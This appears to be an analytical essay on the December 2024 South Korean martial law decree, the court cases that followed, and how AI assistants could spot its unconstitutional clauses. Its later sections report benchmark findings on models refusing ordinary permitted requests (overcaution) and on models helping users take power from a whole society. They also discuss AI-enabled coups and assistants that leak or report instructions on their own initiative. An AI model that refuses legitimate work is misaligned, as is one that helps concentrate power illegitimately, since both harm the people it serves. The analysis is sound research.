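The judges who acquitted Ahn reasoned that he could hardly have known what martial law involved, because he had left with his troops before the decree came out. Their reasoning implies that an officer who had read it would have had more difficulty claiming ignorance. The special counsel's team objects that a court should consider the whole mission, not only the moment when an officer received his first order. That objection is fair for anyone who could have read the decree on a phone on the way, although officers leading troops in the middle of the night have other demands on their attention.

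Being a field commander did not in itself protect an officer from punishment. In August 2026 the same court sentenced Kim Hyun-tae, who led a special forces unit at the Assembly, to 12 years in prison and the brigade commander Lee Sang-hyun to 10, according to 윤 (2026), *내란 도모 못하도록 경종 울려야”… 법원, ‘계엄 가담’ 김현태 징역 12년 선고*. Both had taken troops to help blockade the building.

### Han Duck-soo and proof of purpose

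Prime Minister Han Duck-soo had the decree before the public heard of martial law, Justice Oh Kyeong-mi stated in her dissent when the Supreme Court sent his case back on 19 November 2026. She added that months earlier, lawmakers had asked Han about rumours of a plan to declare martial law and arrest members so that they could not vote to end it, and he had denied the rumours. In her view, Han then learned from the decree that the rumours were true, and he still helped to assemble enough ministers to make the cabinet meeting look valid.

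The trial court had taken a similar view. In January 2026 it sentenced Han to 23 years, eight more than the special counsel had asked for, because he had helped make the declaration look procedurally proper. JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* describes testimony that he signalled the numbers four and one to another minister with his fingers, which the judges took as a sign that he was tracking the quorum. In May the High Court cut the sentence to 15 years.

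The Supreme Court's majority did not accept arranging the meeting as proof that Han shared Yoon's purpose. It held that proposing such a meeting could be a proper part of a prime minister's job, since the law requires one. It reasoned that an official does not have to decide whether to join in until after the declaration.

That last step is the weakest part of the ruling. 한겨레21, in a sharply critical analysis of the judgment, argues that the reasoning suits a coup by outsiders, who arrive without warning. When a president plans to seize power from above, senior officials may learn of it in advance and have their best chance to stop it before the announcement. Han had the text of clause 1 before the announcement.

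Even so, someone can know that a decree is unlawful without wanting it to succeed. A prime minister might insist on a cabinet meeting in the hope that his colleagues will change the president's mind. Han says he opposed martial law, and EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Supreme Court Sends Han’s Martial Law Case Back* (2026) quotes him as saying he "never agreed to it or tried to help". His possession of the decree is strong evidence about what he knew, but much weaker evidence about what he intended.

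The ruling also requires prosecutors to prove more against every other defendant. Under earlier case law, a defendant had the purpose of subverting the constitution if they knew their actions might do so. Prosecutors must now show that the defendant aimed at that result or accepted it. 한겨레21 reports that all three dissenters agreed with this change, although they would have convicted Han.

After the declaration, Han pressed ministers for signatures and discussed how to blockade the Assembly and cut off media outlets' power and water. His guilt for these acts is less settled than early reports such as Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial in ex-PM Han's insurrection* (2026) suggested. 한겨레21 quotes the Supreme Court as writing only that there is ample room to find the necessary purpose, and the High Court must now decide. Song Seung-yong, a judge with almost 25 years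 on the bench, complained on the courts' internal message board that even he could not easily understand the ruling.

However, the majority wrote that there was no room for doubt that martial law itself was unconstitutional and unlawful.

### Is it a crime to stay silent?

Korean law can punish a person for failing to prevent harm, but only if the person had a legal duty to prevent it and enough control over events to do so easily. The Supreme Court stated this rule in 2015 when it convicted the captain of the *Sewol*, a ferry that sank with heavy loss of life, of murder by omission. Prosecutors tried to apply the rule to Han for not stopping martial law through a real cabinet debate. According to Yonhap's review of the cases, the courts found that Yoon controlled the situation and that a debate would probably not have stopped him.

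A trial court reached the same result for Choo Kyung-ho, who led Yoon's party in the Assembly and did not vote. It could not find that he controlled events, and the other parties had enough members to end martial law without the 108 in his party.

Two military lawyers, whose job was to give legal advice, are accused of failing to give it. Hong Chang-sik, the defence ministry's legal chief at the time, is on trial for neglecting his duty by not giving the minister and deputy minister the advice they needed. Prosecutors have asked for one year in prison, and the court will rule on 22 December 2026. The case against Kim Sang-hwan, the army's legal chief, includes the allegation that he failed to advise Park that martial law was unlawful. The courts must first decide whether the law required the two men to give advice that nobody had asked for.

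Kim Myung-soo, who chaired the Joint Chiefs, faces the gravest accusation of this kind. Prosecutors say he watched in real time as soldiers blockaded the Assembly, did nothing to stop them and ignored his staff's suggestion to withdraw them. Kim says he no longer had operational command under martial law. Prosecutors have asked for a 15-year sentence, and the court will give its verdict on 24 December.

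## Which signs could an AI assistant have found in the text within minutes?

Investigators say that Lee Kwang-woo, who headed the bodyguard division of the Presidential Security Service, asked ChatGPT about "martial law", "declaration of martial law" and "dissolution of the National Assembly", according to Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President’s Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About ‘Martial Law’* (2025). The article takes the time, 20:30 on 3 December, from the Korean daily The Hankyoreh. Yoon declared martial law on air almost two hours later, so if that time is right, Lee would have known about the plan in advance. Lee's lawyer did not deny the questions, but said that Lee had asked them after the declaration and that investigators had made mistakes in the digital forensics.

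An ordinary time zone error could produce this disagreement. Software often stores times in Coordinated Universal Time, nine hours behind Korean time, so a question typed at 05:30 on 4 December, after martial law had ended, would be stamped 20:30 on 3 December. This is only a possibility, since the lawyer's reported complaint was general. Chatbot records are also a fairly new kind of evidence. *Conversational AI forensics*, by Cho, Park and colleagues, examines them using ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude.

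The questions surfaced in a separate investigation. The Security Service had stopped investigators from detaining Yoon in January 2025, and by March Lee was accused of obstructing them and of telling subordinates to delete phone records (The Korea Times' *Court reviews arrest warrants for 2 presidential security officials* (2025)). A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison in July 2026. *‘Blocking the Arrest of Yoon Suk-yeol’ Presidential Security Service executives* (Choi, 2026) reports the verdict but does not mention ChatGPT, and the dispute over the timing is unresolved.

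According to The Asia Business Daily, investigators found that Lee Jin-woo, the capital defence commander, had also looked up on his phone whether the president can dissolve the National Assembly, and had searched for tools that open or break doors.

An assistant could have answered both men in one sentence, because the 1987 constitution gives the president no such power. It should answer, because anyone watching the address had good reason to ask the same thing, and explaining the law does not restrict anybody's rights. But if asked to write the decree or broadcast it as an order, an assistant that complied would be carrying out part of the plan. It would also have more information to judge by, since such a request has to include the decree's contents.

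### A request to draft the decree in late November

Suppose that in the last week of November 2024 a user gives an assistant the six clauses of a martial law commander's proclamation and asks it to draft the text in formal Korean. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, was writing the real proclamation at about that time.

The assistant could read the request, the constitution, the Martial Law Act and, with a search tool, the older decrees, the court rulings on them and the day's news. It could not know who the user was, what the president intended or what the intelligence services had told him. It should therefore start with the checks that need none of this:

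1. **Can the body that ends martial law still meet?** Clause 1 forbids it to, which conflicts with Article 77(5) of the constitution.
2. **Is every restricted subject on the legal lists?** The Assembly is missing from both Article 77(3) and Article 9 of the Act. An assistant that reads the Korean text also avoids the ambiguous English word "government".
3. **Is martial law in force?** It is not, so there is no commander to sign the draft. That proves little, because armies prepare texts for emergencies that may never come.
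4. **Does the draft look like a contingency text?** Officers preparing for an invasion would leave the date and the area blank. The decree that reached General Park already had a starting time in it, 22:00. If the November request also gave a date and an hour, somebody would be scheduling an emergency.
5. **What emergency does the preamble describe?** It mentions "anti-state forces" inside the country, but no enemy army and no riot.

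A news search would also have shown that in September 2024 a senior official in Yoon's office called talk of martial law illogical, because the Assembly would lift it immediately (Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office Calls Opposition's Martial Law Preparation Allegations "Unreasonable False Political Offensive"*). Clause 1 would have removed that obstacle.

The checks give the assistant enough reason not to write clause 1 for use as a real order. They do not show that the user is planning a coup, since a law student or a novelist could send the same list of clauses. They also work only if the assistant sees the whole text. A user could ask for the clause on strikes in one conversation and the clause on doctors in another, and neither request would contain a decisive sign.

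A request to modernise Proclamation No. 10 of 1980 would be harder for an assistant to recognise as a warning sign. The ban on political activity would already be in the historical text, and the user would seem to want only editing. The assistant would have to consider what the finished text would order, regardless of where the words came from.

### A request to broadcast it at 23:25

Suppose a broadcaster uses an AI assistant to prepare on-screen notices. At about 23:25 on 3 December, the assistant receives the decree with an instruction to put it out at once as an official order, in the name of the Martial Law Command.

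By then the assistant has the final text, and it can find Yoon's address and the first objections from the leaders of both main parties. It can't find reports of the helicopters landing at 23:48 or the vote at 01:01, because neither has happened yet. It may not find another copy of the decree to compare with its own, because Yonhap's is timestamped 23:34.

The first step is to check clause 1 against Article 77, which takes less than a minute. A newsroom would normally start by confirming that the decree is genuine. That is sensible for a news story, but it may take several telephone calls, and this instruction does not depend on the answer. Nobody should broadcast a forged decree as an official order, and if the decree is genuine, clause 1 goes beyond anything the commander may order. Translation adds little risk, since the Reuters version that RNZ carried and the one in an academic journal's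 supplement both ban the Assembly's activities, though their wording differs.

The assistant should then compare the reasons in the address with the conditions for martial law, and the stated starting time with the current time. Meanwhile, someone can call the defence ministry to confirm the text and the Speaker's office to ask whether Yoon has notified the Assembly.

An AI assistant could not have checked the cabinet meeting. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Interior Official*, even the government office that normally runs these State Council meetings was not there, which its officials told parliament was unprecedented.

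The order of the questions matters as much as access to the texts. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, had both texts and still closed the Assembly, because he treated the decree as his legal basis for doing so. He needed to ask first whether a commander could legally issue such a decree.

The decree has no instructions about shelters, evacuation or air raids, and its only deadline gives doctors 48 hours to return to work. The assistant could therefore spend ten minutes checking it without delaying a warning that people needed to survive an attack. If a separate missile warning arrived in the same minute, the assistant could broadcast it immediately and keep checking the decree.

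### The table of signs

In the table, a decisive sign is enough by itself to show that the decree was unconstitutional, whatever facts come out later. A supporting sign counts against the decree, but facts the reader cannot see might explain it. An ambiguous sign also occurs under lawful martial law.

| Sign | Rule it breaks | Information needed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 bans all the Assembly's activities, with no exception for a vote to end martial law | Constitution, Article 77(5) | Decree and constitution | Decisive |
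| The Assembly is not among the subjects for special measures | Constitution, Article 77(3); Martial Law Act, Article 9 | Decree, constitution and Act | Decisive |
| Clause 1 suspends every political party | Constitution, Article 8 | Decree and constitution | Supporting |
| Clause 3 controls all media, with no limit of place, time or subject | Constitution, Article 21; military need under Article 9 of the Act | Decree, constitution, Act and some idea of the military situation | Supporting |
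| Clause 2 bans "fake news" without defining it | Requirement that criminal law be clear | Decree and the 2018 Supreme Court rulings | Supporting |
| Clause 5 orders doctors back to work | Military need under Article 9 of the Act | Decree, Act and news of the medical dispute | Supporting |
| The stated reasons include no war and no breakdown of order | Constitution, Article 77(1); Article 2 of the Act | Address and knowledge of the country | Supporting |
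| The draft has a fixed starting date before any emergency exists | Constitution, Article 77(1) | Draft and calendar (November request only) | Supporting |
| The starting time is earlier than the release | Advance notice under Article 9 of the Act | Decree and clock (broadcast request only) | Ambiguous |
| The closing notice allows arrest and search without a warrant | Constitution, Article 12, unless Article 77(3) lifts it | Decree, constitution and case law | Ambiguous |
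| The Assembly has received no notice of martial law | Constitution, Article 77(4) | An answer from the Speaker's office | Ambiguous in the first hour |

The number of rows is a poor measure of the strength of the case, because several supporting signs rest on the same fact, that South Korea was not at war, and would all weaken if that turned out to be wrong. The two decisive signs also overlap, since both concern clause 1's ban on the Assembly. But they rest on separate paragraphs of Article 77, so a lawyer who explained away the list in one would still have to explain how a banned parliament could hold the vote in the other.

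### Three controls

A list of warning signs is of little use if it flags every wartime decree, or if it works only for the decree it was based on. Changing the facts one at a time shows which signs affect the conclusion.

**The same decree during a real invasion.** If North Korean troops had crossed the border and Park had issued the identical text, the lack of an emergency would no longer be a sign. The order to doctors would also look much less odd with wounded soldiers arriving. Control of the media would still be too broad, but an assistant would have more reason to give the army the benefit of the doubt. Both decisive signs would remain, because both paragraphs of Article 77 still apply in a war. An assistant that objected only to the lack of an emergency would broadcast the ban on parliament.

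If the decree had lacked clause 1 and the events of 3 December had otherwise been the same, both decisive signs would have been missing, along with the ban on parties. The decree would still have been unlawful, since the Constitutional Court found no emergency that could justify any of it. But an assistant could not have found that answer in the text and would have had to rely on its understanding of conditions in South Korea. It could have said that the stated reasons did not seem to meet the legal test and asked for confirmation.

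Checking the text has a real weakness, which is that it catches only plotters who put the worst part of their plan in writing. A careful plotter could leave the Assembly out of the decree and still send soldiers to lock the building. The decrees of 1972 and 1979 did not name the parliament.

The best test for false alarms combines the two changes, with a real invasion and no clause 1. The decree would still be harsh and badly drafted, but a commander might well have power to issue it after some editing. An assistant that refused to help with it at all would be obstructing a country's defence. It could reasonably ask the drafter to define "fake news" and to limit the media clause to military information.

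Ukraine has been under martial law since February 2022, as Umeda notes. Its 2015 Law on the Legal Regime of Martial Law restricts much of what the Korean decree restricted. It forbids strikes and mass gatherings, lets the authorities regulate the media, and rules out elections while martial law lasts. In March 2022 the country's security council also suspended eleven parties over links to Russia. An assistant that reacted to harsh wording would react to Ukraine's measures too.

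But Article 10 of the same law forbids ending the parliament's powers during martial law. The constitution requires parliament to approve the president's decree within two days, and extends parliament's term if it would otherwise expire. Members have continued to meet and have repeatedly voted to prolong martial law.

Ukraine's suspension of parties and its postponed elections are open to criticism, and the Korean articles in the table do not apply there. But the question behind the first row, whether the body that controls the emergency can still meet, applies to both countries. Ukraine's parliament could still meet, while Park's decree barred South Korea's National Assembly from doing so.

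### Hindsight, forgeries and exercises

Anyone who draws up such a table after the Constitutional Court's ruling knows where to look. The table begins with Article 77(5), as the court did. This hindsight is hard to remove completely, but a Justice Ministry official testified that he had matched clause 1 to Article 77(5) on the night of the decree, before the court had ruled.

The wording of a question can also introduce hindsight. Asia Business Daily's *Why ChatGPT Compared South Korea's Martial Law Crisis to "Maduro"* reports that ChatGPT, when asked in December 2024 about keywords summing up the crisis, named Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. The columnist found the comparison apt. But a summary written after the troops had withdrawn already contains most of the verdict, so we can learn little from the answer about how ChatGPT would have judged the decree at 23:25. A fair test would give an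 assistant only the decree, the address and the law.

Forgery was a reasonable worry that night, since most South Koreans under 50 could barely remember martial law. A photograph of armoured vehicles on the streets of Seoul spread online as a picture of the army's deployment. Taiwan FactCheck Center (2024) ran a reverse image search and traced it to a newspaper report about a training exercise in January. Its staff also found no Yonhap reports of tanks on the streets, and the Taiwanese correspondents they asked in South Korea had heard of none.

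The same steps work for a text, and an assistant should take them before reporting the decree as news. But a genuine document can still be unlawful. Park knew that his decree came from the defence minister and issued it on the minister's word. Official paperwork can also be misleading. A court sentenced Kang Eui-gu, a presidential secretary, to 18 months in prison for creating a cover for the martial law proclamation on 6 December, three days after it was issued (The Korea Times' *Ex-presidential secretary sentenced to 1 1/2 yrs in prison*).

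A user might also say that the draft is for an exercise, a film or a class. This will often be true, since officers do rehearse martial law and a film about December 2024 needs the decree as a prop. An assistant cannot check the claim, but it can mark every clause as fictional and invent the commander's name, which makes the draft useless for anything else. An honest screenwriter loses almost nothing. If the user then asks for a clean copy with a serving general's name and tonight's date, they are making a different request.

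In a military exercise, officers would normally practise orders that they could lawfully give, and no commander could lawfully give clause 1. An instructor might want it as an example of an illegal order, but then the exercise should include a note explaining why it is illegal. At 23:25 the notice was bound for a live channel, where viewers would take the decree as real, so claiming that it was part of an exercise would not help.

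### Whether only courts may judge

It would be worrying if an AI system decided for itself which government orders were valid. South Korea has a Constitutional Court to rule on that, and lawyers disagree in good faith. More than three weeks after the decree, the former defence minister's lawyers still maintained that Yoon had acted within the law and the constitution (The Korea Times' *Ex-defense minister defends Yoon over botched martial law plot* (2024)).

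If an assistant declines to broadcast the decree, the decree keeps whatever legal force it had, the command can find another announcer, and a court can still rule on the matter. But broadcasting it would not be neutral, because viewers would have treated the notice as binding for hours or days before any judge saw it.

Korean courts also expect people to think about legality before they act. Lee Kwang-woo's superiors at the Security Service blocked Yoon's arrest after the service's own legal officer had repeatedly told them they had no basis for it. Choi reports that the judges counted those briefings against them and doubted that they had made earnest efforts to avoid breaking the law. A short warning from an assistant, naming clause 1 and Article 77(5), could similarly give honest officials a reason to stop and make it harder for dishonest ones to claim ignorance.

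The ban on the Assembly doesn't require weighing the worry about overreach. That worry applies more to the lower rows of the table, such as the one on warrants, where an assistant should describe the doubt and leave the decision to people with the authority to make it.

### Reporting the decree as news

A broadcaster can still give the public the decree's full text by reporting it as news. An announcer who reads out "All political activities are prohibited" in the name of the Martial Law Command is delivering the command's order for it. Introducing the text with "The Martial Law Command has announced a ban on all political activities" tells viewers what the command is trying to do.

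News of this kind helped people that night. Bizhankook, a Korean news site, reported the declaration along with both party leaders' objections and told readers that the Assembly could lift martial law under Article 77. Kim (2024), in *S. Korea*, describes two and a half hours of fear among human rights activists, one of whom fled to Myeongdong Cathedral to avoid arrest. People in that position needed to know quickly what the army was threatening to do, and they would have been among the last to find out if every assistant and editor had suppressed the decree because it was unlawful.

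Reporting the decree can still help the command, because the decree was meant to make people stay at home, and a copy on screen with no source or context would look just like an official notice. A useful report would name the Martial Law Command as the source and give the time of release. It would also mention that the constitution lets the Assembly vote to end martial law, although clause 1 of the decree forbids the Assembly to meet. An assistant could have written that at 23:30 without predicting how any court would rule.

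Whether publishing the decree is reporting or giving an order depends on the channel as well as the wording. A translation for foreign residents, or a full copy on a news site under the heading "text of the decree", is reporting. Sending the same text to every telephone through the government's emergency alert system is giving an order, because people receive such alerts as instructions. A newsreader could be doing either, depending on whether the script attributed the decree to the command or spoke on the command's behalf. The assistant at the broadcaster could therefore offer to rewrite the 23:25 notice as a news item, which would give viewers all six clauses and leave out only the claim that they had to obey.

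## Would today's AI systems notice these signs and decline?

Today's AI systems could very probably find the conflict between clause 1 and Article 77 if someone asked them to check. They are much less certain to check without being asked and then decline to draft or broadcast the decree. In a test published in October 2026, language models refused only 41.3% of requests to take power from a whole society.

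### Reading Korean law

There is little evidence on how AI systems handle Korean law itself. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes earlier work in which models extracted the facts and sentencing details from Korean judgments after very little training. Another team built a set of expert-checked legal questions whose answers must cite the statute they rely on. The paper calls models promising at understanding Korean legal texts, but lists fully grounded and verifiable answers as a remaining challenge.

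Bar exams in other countries test legal reasoning more directly. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports that a model passed Japan's exam in its authentic format, in which candidates judge several propositions together. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), which uses free-text questions from the Greek bar exam, only the two smallest models scored below the passing mark of 6, at 5.51 and 4.41. All the models did worst at citing the right articles of law. *LEXam* (2025), a set of 7,537 questions from 340 law exams in English and German, found that models struggled with open questions that required several steps of reasoning. *GreekBarBench* and *LEXam* both date from May 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the best models still get wrong.

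Comparing the decree with Article 77 is easier than most of the other checks. The two texts fill a couple of pages, and a user can paste both into the request, so the assistant doesn't have to remember the constitution. The conflict with Article 77(5) is easy to see with the texts side by side. The argument from Article 77(3) is a little harder because the assistant has to notice that the legislature is missing from a list.

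The Greek results suggest that a likely mistake is spotting the problem but citing the wrong paragraph. An editor in a hurry might then dismiss a correct warning. An assistant can reduce that risk by quoting the cited paragraph alongside the clause.

But candidates taking a bar exam know that there is a legal problem to solve. Of the two users imagined earlier, one wants formal Korean and the other wants an on-screen notice, and neither asks a legal question. A model that can pass a bar exam could still correct only the grammar of clause 1.

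### What the developers' rules require

Among developers' published rules for model behaviour, the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has the most detailed wording relevant to the two requests. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to it in December 2025 and August 2026, and OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version groups the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

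The 2025 version opens with red lines that apply wherever OpenAI's models are used. OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". The red lines don't mention coups or press censorship, but clause 1's ban on parliament, parties and rallies directly erodes civic participation. An assistant that follows this rule should therefore refuse to write clause 1 for real use or to broadcast it as an order.

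An assistant should also operate within "applicable legal constraints", including local law, as long as this is consistent with the red lines. This rule could mislead a careless assistant, because the decree looked like local law at 23:25 on 3 December. But the constitution is also local law and outranks a general's order, so an assistant that accepted the decree as law would repeat the police chief's mistake.

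OpenAI's rules give governments and armies no special authority over a model. OpenAI's own rules rank first, then instructions from the company that built the application, then the user's. Quoted text and attached files have no authority unless one of these instructions gives it to them. So clause 3, which puts all media under the Martial Law Command, would not bind an assistant at a broadcaster. The assistant would still have to follow the broadcaster's own instruction to air the decree, unless it conflicted with a higher-ranking one.

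| Rule in the 2025 Model Spec | Request to draft the decree | Request to broadcast it as an order |
|---|---|---|
| No erosion of civic participation | Decline clause 1 for real use | Decline |
| Follow applicable law | Check the draft against the constitution | The same, although the command has now issued the decree |
| Take care with actions that are hard to undo | Little bearing, since the user can still change a draft | Ask for confirmation before anything goes on air |
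| Assume good intentions | Offer a version clearly marked as an example | Offer a news report with the full text |
| Do not act as an enforcer of laws | Do not report the user to anyone | Do not secretly alter or leak the text |

The last rule separates declining from intervening. An assistant that openly refuses to write clause 1 leaves the user free to go elsewhere, but if it alerts a newspaper, it is pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI leaves outside reporting to its staff, who review suspicious cases and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. A police referral might not have helped in South Korea, because the chief of the national police was about to close the Assembly.

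The main argument for helping with the draft is that the user probably means well, since most people who ask about martial law are students, writers or worried citizens. OpenAI also tells its models not to refuse unless the rules require it. Good intentions are harder to presume if the user wants a clean text with a real general's name and a date next week.

Anthropic published a constitution for its model, Claude, in January 2026. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models handle requests about power, cites it for the principle that models should not help concentrate power illegitimately. Clause 1 fits that description closely, so the principle supports declining it in both requests. The principle gives less guidance on clause 3, because a commander has some lawful power over the press. A warning and an offer of narrower wording would suit that clause better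 than a refusal.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct cannot explain how any AI assistant behaves today, because the company released it on 14 September 2026 to guide models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft mainly aims to keep future AI under human control, which *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) links to growing worry across the industry. It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's report on the draft.

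Whether human control requires an assistant to help carry out the decree depends on whose control is meant, because there were people on both sides. If it means control by whoever gives the instruction, the assistant obeys the general, but if it means a society's control of its own government, the assistant should not help shut the parliament. An assistant can decline and still accept being switched off, and the broadcaster could then air the notice by hand.

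### How models respond to requests for power

Tests show how far models follow their developers' published rules. Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests in English in which a user wants to shift power, and 192 control requests that shift no power but that a cautious model might still refuse. They sent each request to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. An automated judge counted a response as a refusal only if nothing significant in it advanced the user's goal.

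| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| The same, where the loser is an individual | 13.8% |
| The same, where the loser is a whole society | 41.3% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

The decree belongs with the requests to take power from a society. Models seem to treat these as more serious, since they refused them three times as often as requests to take power from one person. The refusal rate for the control requests did not rise in the same way. But models still helped with most of the requests to take power from a society.

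The figure can't be applied to the decree, and it could be too high or too low. Martorell and colleagues excluded illegal means, and the users in their study did not say how they planned to get power. Clause 1 contains unlawful means, which should make refusal more likely. But every user in the study openly asked for help to shift power. Someone who asks for six clauses in formal Korean presents that request as a language task, and a model may treat it as one.

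The researchers did not count a model as refusing if it warned the user and then helped anyway. With the decree, such a response might be enough to stop an honest official, but not the defence minister.

The researchers also switched off the reasoning that many models do before they answer. In a preliminary check on eight models, reasoning made refusals less frequent on average, even though it might be expected to help a model see what a request would lead to. Reasoning may have led the models to find good grounds to help with lawful requests, or to abandon a sound initial inclination to refuse.

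Korean was not among the eight languages in the study. Averaged over all the models, language made little difference, at most five percentage points for any type of request. Language affected individual models much more, and in different ways, so a model that declines to write the decree when asked in English might still write it when asked in Korean.

When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal also roughly doubled for requests that shifted power, although the gap was smaller where a whole society would lose power. This could matter in a newsroom where one program passes the command's text to another. The researchers point out that it also gives the first program a reason to pose as a person.

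### Requests to get round the decree

On the night of the decree, far more people had reason to ask for help resisting it than carrying it out. A member of parliament might have asked how to get past the police line, and a reporter how to publish despite clause 3. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested requests of this kind.

The researchers had a model generate 1,290 cases in which someone wants to break a rule. Some are controls, in which the rule is fair. In the rest, the rule is unjust, absurd, unfairly applied, open to a good exception, or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The last group covers bodies that seized power or exceeded their jurisdiction, as General Park did in clause 1. The researchers checked the cases and kept only those where a reasonable person would see the fault at once.

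The 18 model configurations tested refused 75.4% of requests to get round a defective rule, counting sympathetic answers without usable help as refusals. They did somewhat better when the rule came from an illegitimate authority, helping the user in 32.9% of cases. In one example, a journalist living under authoritarian censorship sends two models the same request for help. One offers practical advice and the other declines.

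In many of these refusals, the model had noticed the problem with the rule. Models discussed what was wrong with it in 57.5% of all cases and in more than half of the refusals. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers found that the automated judge gave models too much credit for engaging with the defect. The users had also described the problem in their messages, whereas a person asking an assistant to lay out the decree for broadcast would not point out what is wrong with it.

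A model may therefore notice the conflict with Article 77 and still not act on it. Worse, a model might treat any official-looking rule as binding, and so help a general word the ban but refuse to help a member of parliament get around it. The two studies can't establish that a single model does both, because they tested different sets of models and defined refusal differently.

Neither study used the decree of 3 December 2024, and there may be no published test that does. Models also change quickly. Pattison and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI had a new flagship model by July.

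A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could give each model the decree in Korean, once as a drafting job and once as a broadcast notice, and record whether it complies, warns or declines. They would also need control versions that omit clause 1 or are set during a real invasion. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything containing the words "martial law" would score perfectly.

### Should a model judge a government's order?

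The case for refusal starts from the fact that seizing power takes many people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Martorell and colleagues describe work on this danger as largely theoretical, but on 3 December reluctant fire officials, soldiers and police slowed the plan down, and that check would be lost if software carried out every order immediately.

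Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argue for "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and on this view a program that does a soldier's work should also refuse such orders.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* cautions that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Few South Koreans would want an American company's opinion of their president to determine what AI systems show them.

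An assistant can check clause 1 against the country's own constitution without having an opinion of the president, and a supporter of Yoon should get the same result as an opponent. OpenAI also sets its own red lines, so it has already accepted that some instructions are unacceptable no matter who gives them.

That reply works well for South Korea in 2024 but badly for the country at the end of 1972, under Park Chung-hee's new constitution, because an assistant that only followed the law would have had much less to object to then. A rule against eroding civic participation would still apply, but the model would have to make a political judgement to follow it, which is what the critics fear. A developer cannot avoid this choice by having its models obey governments, because obeying Park would also have had political consequences.

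A more practical danger is failing people in a real emergency. Suppose North Korea has attacked, the martial law command orders a city to evacuate, and the broadcaster's AI assistant declines to help announce the order because it restricts movement. A human announcer who made this mistake would affect one station, but if many stations use the same model, the mistake could happen at all of them at once.

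In PowerBench, the models that refused the most power grabs also tended to refuse the most control requests, so refusal seems to be more a general habit than a judgement about power. Grok 4 was the most helpful model in *Blind Refusal*. It assisted with 58.0% of requests to get round bad rules, but also with 33.5% of requests to break fair ones. Training models only to be warier of decrees might make them warier in general, including of air-raid warnings.

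An assistant would reduce this risk by declining only when an order stops the body that can end the emergency from meeting. It could still pass on evacuation routes, curfews and shelter addresses without delay. Declining clause 1 would not weaken the country's defence, even during an invasion. This rule would miss a plot whose orders don't mention parliament, so an assistant would have to send doubtful cases of that kind to a person.

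A user can also invent an emergency. OpenAI tells its models not to reinterpret their highest rules even if a message claims that thousands will die. This protects against a plotter with a false story, but an honest officer in a real war would make the same plea. The narrow rule handles this better than a broad one because the assistant's answer on clause 1 is the same whether or not the officer is telling the truth.

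Refusal may also achieve very little. The defence minister wrote the decree from old documents, and nothing suggests that he needed AI to do it. Average refusal rates in PowerBench ranged from 1.3% for the most compliant model to 35.2% for the least, so someone whose request is refused can try another model. Several of the models in *Blind Refusal* are open-weight, so people can run them on their own computers, where no company reviews their requests.

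This objection is convincing for the drafting request, where a refusal delays a determined user by a few minutes, but it is weaker for the broadcast. At 23:25 a station can't easily replace the system that puts notices on its screens, and the command wanted the public to obey that night. If the system paused, an editor would have to look at the text and might be the first person in the building to compare clause 1 with the constitution.
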